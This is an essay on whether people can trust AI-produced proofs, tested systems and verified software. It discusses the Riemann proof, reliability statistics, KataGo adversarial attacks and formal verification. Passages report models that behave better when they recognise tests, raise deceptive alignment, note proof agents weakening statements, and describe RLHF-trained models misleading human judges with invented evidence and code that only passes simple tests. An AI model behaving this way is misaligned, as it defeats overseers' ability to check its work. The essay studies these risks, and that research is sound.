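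One is a test for whether a large number n is prime, which Gary Miller published in 1976 and Eric Bach later made more precise. A computer runs a quick calculation with every whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², which for a hundred-digit n means up to about 106,000 calculations. If n isn't prime, at least one of them will reveal it. But Miller and Bach could prove this only by assuming the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge's release covers these functions, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's test without having read the proof.

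However, the programmer can rely only on what the theorem states. For example, in 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that there are infinitely many primes p whose reciprocal 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does after six. His proof assumes the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which Alpöge's release did not cover. A person has to know something about how the release's method works to judge whether it would also work for this family.

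It is also normal for the first proof of a theorem to be a bad one. Mathematicians proved the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are, in 1896, but Donald Newman did not find a proof a few pages long until 1980. People who set out to simplify the Riemann proof know that the theorem is true, and they can use Lean to check at each stage that their version is still correct. On this view, the 17 million lines are a good start. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who tells students that understanding is the goal, writes that mathematicians who want to understand have a lot to look forward to, though those who want personal glory may be in the wrong place or time.

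Bessis accepts that knowing a fact without understanding it has some value, though he thinks people shouldn't stop there. He makes an exception for the four-colour theorem, because he suspects it has no proof much better than a long list of cases. If he is right, some proofs will always be incomplete by Tao's rule, and the most anyone can do is explain why no better proof exists.

### Two weeks of digestion

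Alpöge expected others to simplify his argument soon, and they did. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems, which Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The new proof is about 300,000 lines long in a version meant for readers and 76,000 in a compact one, which six checkers accepted the next day.

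People also began to explain the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), sets out the overall plan. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x would sometimes rise far above its expected value. But the proof's main estimate shows that there are long stretches, arbitrarily far out, in which sums of this kind exceed their expected value by hardly more than the square root of x. This is a contradiction, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

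Number theorists are familiar with this kind of reasoning. The difficulty is in the main estimate, which uses a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI models, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but the estimate depends on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. So people could explain how the proof ends well before they could explain its hardest part.

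McBurnett lists several other efforts from the first ten days, including a 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust. The Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne has since given a talk on the proof to a packed lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This is quick progress through Tao's third stage, and it counts against Bessis's fear that nobody would bother to clean up. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October are likely to get as much attention.

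The company Axiom used the method to extend the hypothesis to further families of functions, subject to three published theorems. It did this within ten days, while the available explanations still had large gaps. De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to be intelligible partly so that mathematicians can build on them, but people working with AI can apparently make some progress before anyone has a full explanation.

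People can still understand a proof that was produced with AI. On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. Alpöge was an author of all three, and all had relied heavily on AI. The first, about the equations for a frictionless fluid, had a paper that people could read. The second, about Navier–Stokes, had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last. In September, Tao (2026) had described how Alpöge and his co-author Tristan Buckmaster spent weeks reworking a related proof, after which Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him over the phone. How well people understand a proof seems to depend a lot on whether its authors do this work before they publish.

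Models may also write proofs that are harder to read. Li and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, letting them cite the earlier propositions each time. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and other basic principles, compared with 13% in the standard English edition of Euclid. The models tended to argue from these principles where Euclid cited a later, more powerful result. Part of the difference is that the models were more thorough, since Euclid often uses a definition without citing it. About two thirds of one model's proofs followed the same route as Euclid's, in more or less detail. Still, if models do the same in research, readers will have fewer familiar theorems to help them follow a proof.

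Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects to digesting AI proofs at all. Weinreich thinks mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, so they lose the main benefit if AI writes both the proof and the explanation. Similarly, a novice can beat one of two grandmasters at chess by passing each one's moves to the other, but this doesn't show any skill at chess. The warning is fair, because AI models helped write several of the guides to the Riemann proof. Tao's rule offers some protection, because a person who had only passed on an AI's output would struggle to give an expert talk and answer questions. But Weinreich exaggerates how much mathematicians have to write for themselves, since they learned most of what they know from proofs that other people wrote.

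### Things made to be used

The argument that an unexplained proof is unfinished depends on the purpose of mathematics, and most designs and computer systems have a different purpose. Green's sorting network worked for nearly fifty years before Sergeev published an explanation of it, and people who only wanted to sort sixteen numbers had no reason to wait for the explanation.

Explanation can matter more when people want to change a design, but even then they may be able to generate a new one instead. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary search program had designed. The antennas looked like bent paper clips, with no obvious logic to the bends. During development, NASA changed the planned orbit, and the first design no longer met the requirements. An engineer who had designed an antenna and understood it might have adjusted it. The team instead ran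 the program again with the new requirements and had a new antenna to test within about a month.

This worked because the engineers could specify what they needed from the antenna and measure whether they had it. Under those conditions, people can replace an opaque solution without understanding it. They are worse off if they cannot write an adequate specification or have to repair the system while it is running. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would stay valid whatever happened in the world, but software that controls a power grid may meet conditions its designers never thought of, and someone may then have to find out within minutes what it is doing and why.

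For systems like this, a version of Tao's rule makes sense for practical reasons, even for people who don't value understanding for its own sake. It would require that somebody can explain the system well enough to repair it and to recognise when it no longer suits its surroundings. Not every user would need to understand it, just as a programmer can use Miller's test without knowing any number theory.

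## Whether test results predict behaviour in new conditions

People who think demonstrated reliability is enough have to explain what past results show about a system's behaviour in untested conditions, such as those the power-grid software might meet. Statisticians can estimate future reliability precisely from past results if the conditions stay the same.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers try it n times. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance is below 5% if p is greater than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1% after 300 trials and one in a million after three million.

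The rule also works for hours of operation. To show that a device fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need roughly three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Engineers have set targets like this for aircraft controls and other systems that can kill people when they fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A tester who ran one such computer would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

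The two NASA researchers also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

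Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote, but different programmers seem to find the same cases hard, so their versions can fail together. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

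Butler and Finelli concluded that people must either lower the reliability target or give up trying to establish by experiment that a system meets it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

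This is a serious problem for a neural network that controls an aircraft, but much less serious for most other uses. A program that sorts photos may be useful even if it fails once in a thousand trials, and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support that rate. Developers can also run trials much faster than inputs arrive in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and testers could try one every tenth of a second, they could expect to test it to the flight computer's standard in 16 days. They set such cases aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Testers also need the right answer to each test case, and finding it may take far longer than running the program.

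### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that p is the same in use as in the tests. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input and say that testers should run a system under "actual operating conditions". Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

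This assumption matters more than the number of tests. Suppose a share s of the cases in real use are unlike anything in the tests, so testers know nothing about how the system will handle them. After n trials without a failure, they can say only that the overall failure rate is below about (1 − s) · 3/n + s. More tests shrink only the first term. If 1% of cases are unfamiliar, the system might still fail on about 1% of cases after three million such trials. That is ten thousand times the limit of one in a million that would apply if every case were familiar.

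The examples that developers hold back from training have the same peculiarities as the rest of the data. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, a case based on a real 2021 study. The images of infected and uninfected patients come from two different public collections. The network does extremely well on held-back images, partly because it has learned to distinguish the collections, for instance by the space above the patient's shoulders. This clue may be worthless in another hospital.

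Vandenburgh thinks the hospital shouldn't trust such a network even if it turns out to be accurate there, because its accuracy would be luck. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock at 8:14 likewise has a true belief only by luck. A reliabilist can reply that patients care whether the diagnosis is right, not whether the doctor has knowledge in the philosopher's sense. But the hospital needs some reason to expect the network to stay accurate, and the test results don't provide one.

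### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. Another program learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

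When the researchers asked the doctors about this, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that had learned this pattern would classify them as low-risk and recommend treating them at home instead of in intensive care.

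Testing the model on held-back patients would not have revealed the danger. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, with 9,847 used for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthma patients in the test group had presumably gone to intensive care too, so a model gained accuracy by predicting that they would survive. A test group ten times as large would only have made the researchers more confident. Cox's warning to Breiman about predictions for new conditions applies here, because using the model would have changed the conditions by changing who got treatment.

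The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They inferred, but never confirmed, that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the networks had learned from the same data. They could have fixed this problem, for example by removing asthma from the data and training again, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't thought of. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. So they chose logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each fact about the patient. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

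Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from these patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 facts about a patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts, and it was at least as accurate as the others they tried. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody in the original project had noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

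This is the best-known argument for readable models in medicine, and it is a good one, but it depends on readers who know some medicine. A reader who sees from a graph that the model treats asthma as protective will suspect a mistake only if they know that asthma is dangerous, so a false pattern that fits doctors' expectations could go unnoticed. A doctor who knew how hospitals treated asthma patients might also have predicted the problem without seeing any model. Computational reliabilism already requires this kind of expert knowledge, so the case is a stronger objection to relying on test scores alone than to reliabilism.

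### A superhuman program that loses to a simple trick

Unlike the pneumonia models, which all learned from misleading data, the Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the rules of Go never change. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go AI. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit this particular opponent. It could query KataGo's network to find out what KataGo would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

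The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search (without looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker. By the 3/n rule, that attacker would win fewer than 0.3% of further games. But the researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and the new attacker won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search.

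The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo normally looks ahead by examining many possible continuations, and with 4,096 search steps per move it is much stronger than the best human players. At this setting, without the added rule, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

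The attacker plays Go very badly. *Human games*, a page on the study's website, records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it in both of their games. His colleague Kellin Pelrine studied the attacker's games and learned its trick. Pelrine ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also beat the program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

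Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. KataGo's long record of success against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to how it would do against someone looking for a weakness.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The old attacker soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against one of the improved networks at 4,096 steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

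| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that show the trick, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more such positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Against the December 2023 network, the attacker's win rate fell to 27% with 65,536 steps of search, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Another attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 steps, but in only 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources. They think training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully,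 but none of the defences they tried stopped new attackers from finding ways to win. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human player can easily learn to avoid.

Go programs still seem to have this weakness despite their strength. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports this as a remark from a livestream, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

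### Models that recognise tests

KataGo played the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, but testers can't assume this about language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial, and some models behave better when they write this.

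People have deliberately built machines that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A similar problem can arise in a language model without anyone programming it in. If developers reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

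A clean test record is much less informative for such a model. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it fails to recognise a share q of the tests. Only the unrecognised tests give evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/(qn). If testers run 10,000 tests and the model recognises 99% of them, they have in effect run 100. They can then conclude only that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time, instead of less than 0.03%. They also need to know q, which they can't find out simply by asking the model.

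Barez and colleagues write that testing and training models on their behaviour is not a robust defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want only while they are training or testing it. A model can recognise a test without being deceptive, though. It might treat an artificial request as a harmless exercise and answer it less carefully than a real one, so that it behaves worse in tests than in real use.

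### Wider tests, monitoring and limits on use

Reliabilists can accept all of this evidence, because they need not claim that a single test score shows a system is reliable. They can recommend better tests, monitoring of the system in use, and limits on where people use it.

The KataGo study supports the case for better tests. The researchers found the weakness by training a program to search for failures, without first understanding the network. When they later looked inside, they found that a few parts of the network reacted differently to rings, but by then they knew what to look for. Similarly, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between Volkswagen cars' laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, not by reading the software. Hospitals can likewise test a network on X-rays from places that supplied none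 of its training data, and developers can test language models on copies of real requests.

But a search for failures doesn't produce a random sample of cases, so testers can't apply the 3/n rule when it finds none. They know only that this search found no failures with this much computing power. Testers also can't copy some conditions safely, as with Bob, the pretend dictator.

Monitoring a system in use avoids the problem of copying real conditions. Self-driving cars show how much evidence it can provide. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. That would have taken a hundred cars, driving day and night, about twelve and a half years. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025, so a large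 fleet can collect this much evidence within a few years. But these miles are weaker evidence of how the cars will behave on roads and in weather they have rarely encountered.

People can learn from monitoring only if they notice failures and the harm from those failures is tolerable. If a hospital sent asthma patients home and some died, each death might look like an ordinary death from pneumonia. Staff would have to compare many patients to see the pattern, and people would have died by then. An alarm based on KataGo's own confidence would not have helped either, because its estimated chance of winning usually stayed high until it was too late to save the game.

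Limits on use can keep a system closer to the conditions in which people tested it. The pneumonia data covered only adults, so a hospital could refuse to use a model trained on that data to assess children. It could also let the model recommend admitting more patients but never sending anyone home. That would have protected the asthma patients even if nobody had noticed the rule, but it would give up much of the saving the project was meant to achieve. Developers can restrict the actions a general-purpose chatbot takes, but they can't limit its users to questions the developers have tested.

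## Whether AI work can be checked outside mathematics

Tests always leave some conditions untried. A proof could cover them, but someone first has to state exactly what the system should do, which is the hard part for most of what people want from AI.

### How much of a task people can write down

The table runs from a task that people can specify almost completely to one that they can hardly specify at all.

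| Task | What people can state exactly | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | The theorem, often in a line or two | Whether anyone can follow the proof |
| Sort a list | Ascending order, with the same items as before | Little besides speed |
| Use memory safely | The program never touches memory it has no right to | Whether the program gives correct results |
| Keep aircraft apart | Which advice is acceptable for a given position and speed of the other aircraft | Faulty sensors, and pilots who do something else |
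| Do no harm | Nothing that people agree on | Nearly everything |

A proof establishes nothing about the items in the last column. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because no formula expresses them, and that "safety" may mean different things in a hospital and an army.

A formal statement can also be wrong when the task is mathematical. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a language model had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study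 the paper cites, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level statements. Lean compiled 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Software adds a second translation, because people often prove things about a mathematical model of a program instead of the program itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps several copies of its data in agreement, it largely reproduced the description in the paper that introduced the general method. The model passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug. Both work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers doubt their own ability to do it, but anyone can confirm the example with 3^x.

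One response is to have people concentrate on the specification. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which a team reviews and approves what a program should do, an AI agent writes the code, and a proof replaces most of the line-by-line review. This seems a sensible use of people's time, but a person or model must still turn the team's intentions into formal statements, which is the step where the translations above went wrong.

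### Neural networks that steer aircraft

The best-known attempt to verify a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

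Developers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice on inputs between those tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to rule this out for whole ranges of inputs. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit passes on its weighted total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given choice of which units pass on 0, the arithmetic is linear, and simplex, a standard method from the 1940s, could determine whether any input in the range leads to bad advice. But there are 2^300 such choices, or about 2 × 10^90.

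The program Reluplex avoids trying every combination of the units' cases. While it searches for an input that violates the property, it lets units temporarily break their rule and repairs them one at a time. It considers a unit's two cases separately only if that unit keeps needing repair. Often, doing this for about a tenth of the units settled the rest. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

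The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on dozens. They showed that 42 networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and that one network would always advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left.

One property required the network to repeat its previous advice or report that the way was clear if that advice was a weak left turn and the other aircraft was at a very different height. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex ran out of time while checking another property, that a network would never advise a strong turn when the two aircraft were far apart in height.

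A third result shows that a specification can be wrong even for one of the best-defined tasks in aviation. The researchers expected that the networks would never give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result, but these were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so they may rate a turn they have already advised above "clear of conflict" even when the other aircraft is far away.

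Katz and colleagues also state two limits of their results. Reluplex used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, so its findings fall slightly short of strict proofs. The findings also cover only the advice. Nobody had shown that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision, and the researchers left that for future work.

Verification tools have since handled much larger networks, but mostly for weaker properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test problems that range from the ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. For the classifier, the tools had to show that small changes to the pixels of certain pictures would not change its answer. This kind of property is useful against somebody who tampers with pictures, but it does not require the answers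 to be correct, so a network that labelled every picture "cat" would also satisfy it.

Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The competition included two image transformers. Their proposers had cut them down to fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of pictures correctly. Moonshot's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is about 20,000 times larger than the biggest network in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem". Even with a perfect tool, someone would still have to specify what a chatbot must never do.

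The physicist Max Tegmark suggests a way around the size problem. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool studied the network and wrote a Python program to do the same thing, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly. This would give Flint the general argument he wanted for a sorting network. But the proof applies only to the program, so people would have to use the program instead of the network. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and addition, like sorting, has an exact specification.

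### Programs that never crash

People have had more success using opaque models to write proofs that verify ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project took its specifications from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on enormous numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Each test is based on the assumption that a program should finish normally on any input. The researchers turned this assumption into a formal statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

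EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs, each of which enters a library at a particular point. The proofs establish that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program finishes without crashing, misusing memory, or failing an assertion (a check written into the code by a programmer). There are far too many such inputs to test, since their number has more than 150 million digits.

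The guarantee assumes a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a processor type called RISC-V. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach. A library that unpacked a file into the wrong text without crashing could also pass, unless an assertion caught the mistake. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) also reports a stronger result, Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, meets its published standard.

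OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, ten times the length of the original Riemann proof. Nobody is going to read them, and people who only want the software to stop crashing have no reason to. During the work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

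This is the best evidence so far for the verification view outside mathematics. The proofs took a few weeks, whereas specialists spent years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash.

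Users also have to trust whatever a proof takes for granted. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests on a verified version of zlib that found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run. The proof had assumed that this software was correct. Anthropic and Theorem reduced the risk by proving properties of compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result. Their proof was for RISC-V processors, however, which most servers and laptops don't use. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common but harder to model.

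### Proofs about the physical world

People can describe exactly how a processor should behave because its designers decide that. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) points out that robots and many other AI systems operate in surroundings that their designers only partly know. Tegmark was more optimistic by 2023. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people could have a powerful AI find proofs about other powerful AI systems.

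Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the code, but not problems with parachutes, dust or a broken transistor. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

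The objection is more serious for living things. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested proving that a machine for making DNA would keep the risk of harm below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from data on that particular body. Scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, roughly the capacity of a thousand large laptops. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

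A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as proof that a DNA machine will not make certain known pathogens, that a computer will not admit anyone without the right password, or that an AI chip will stop working outside a permitted area. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise think that proving easily specified properties would help a great deal long before anyone could formalise "Don't harm humans".

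The reply is fair, but it makes the proposal less attractive. A machine that refuses everything on a list of pathogens may still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Ruling that out would require a model of the body, and Dickson's objection would apply again. Guarantees about chips and passwords are stronger, though they also rely on assumptions about hardware that a determined attacker will try to break.

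Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that a safe system can be proved safe, though a defender of proofs has argued that it does. The theorem says that any statement that is true in every situation compatible with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. But a system might be safe in the world as it is and unsafe in some other situation that the axioms allow, and then its safety can't be proved from them. To prove it, people would have to add true axioms about the world, which they can't get from logic.

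Dickson also predicted that advances in AI would not help much with these difficulties until it was too late. The October project shows how quickly AI can reduce the work of finding proofs, but not that AI can supply the accurate models of bodies or societies that Dickson thought were missing. Hatfield-Dodds approves of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. That seems right for now, because nobody can state the claim that Claude gives good advice precisely enough to prove it, even though Claude can prove that a library never crashes.

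### When people do the checking

For advice, essays, plans and most research, people have to judge the work themselves. Developers also use these judgments in training, rewarding a model for answers that people approve of. If people can't recognise good work, this training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well people can check a model's answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote short programs. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people misjudged the models' work before and after the models were trained to win human approval. The training did not make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by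 24 percentage points for the passages and by 18 for the programs.

To see the effect of such a rise, suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A third of the answers they accept are then wrong. If they accept 64% of the wrong ones instead, that share rises to 44%, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

Without being asked to, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed on harder cases. However, the models were small by present standards, and the people checking their work had little time. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing a few simple tests, which stood in for a hurried reviewer's approval. Developers can use better rewards only if someone can tell which ones are better.

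In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a large model to write solutions that were easier to check. The model solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged its solutions. The large model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so that both models had to improve.

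The researchers also trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them. With the game, people became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though the judge during training was only a small model. However, the game produced a somewhat less accurate model than training for right answers alone.

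People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. A model that learns what a weaker judge finds clear also learns something about how to deceive that judge. The method also requires an answer key, because the researchers had to know which solutions were correct before they could reward them. A model trained to write clearly about school mathematics might also write clearly about other subjects, but the experiment doesn't show this.

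### Debate and other help for judges

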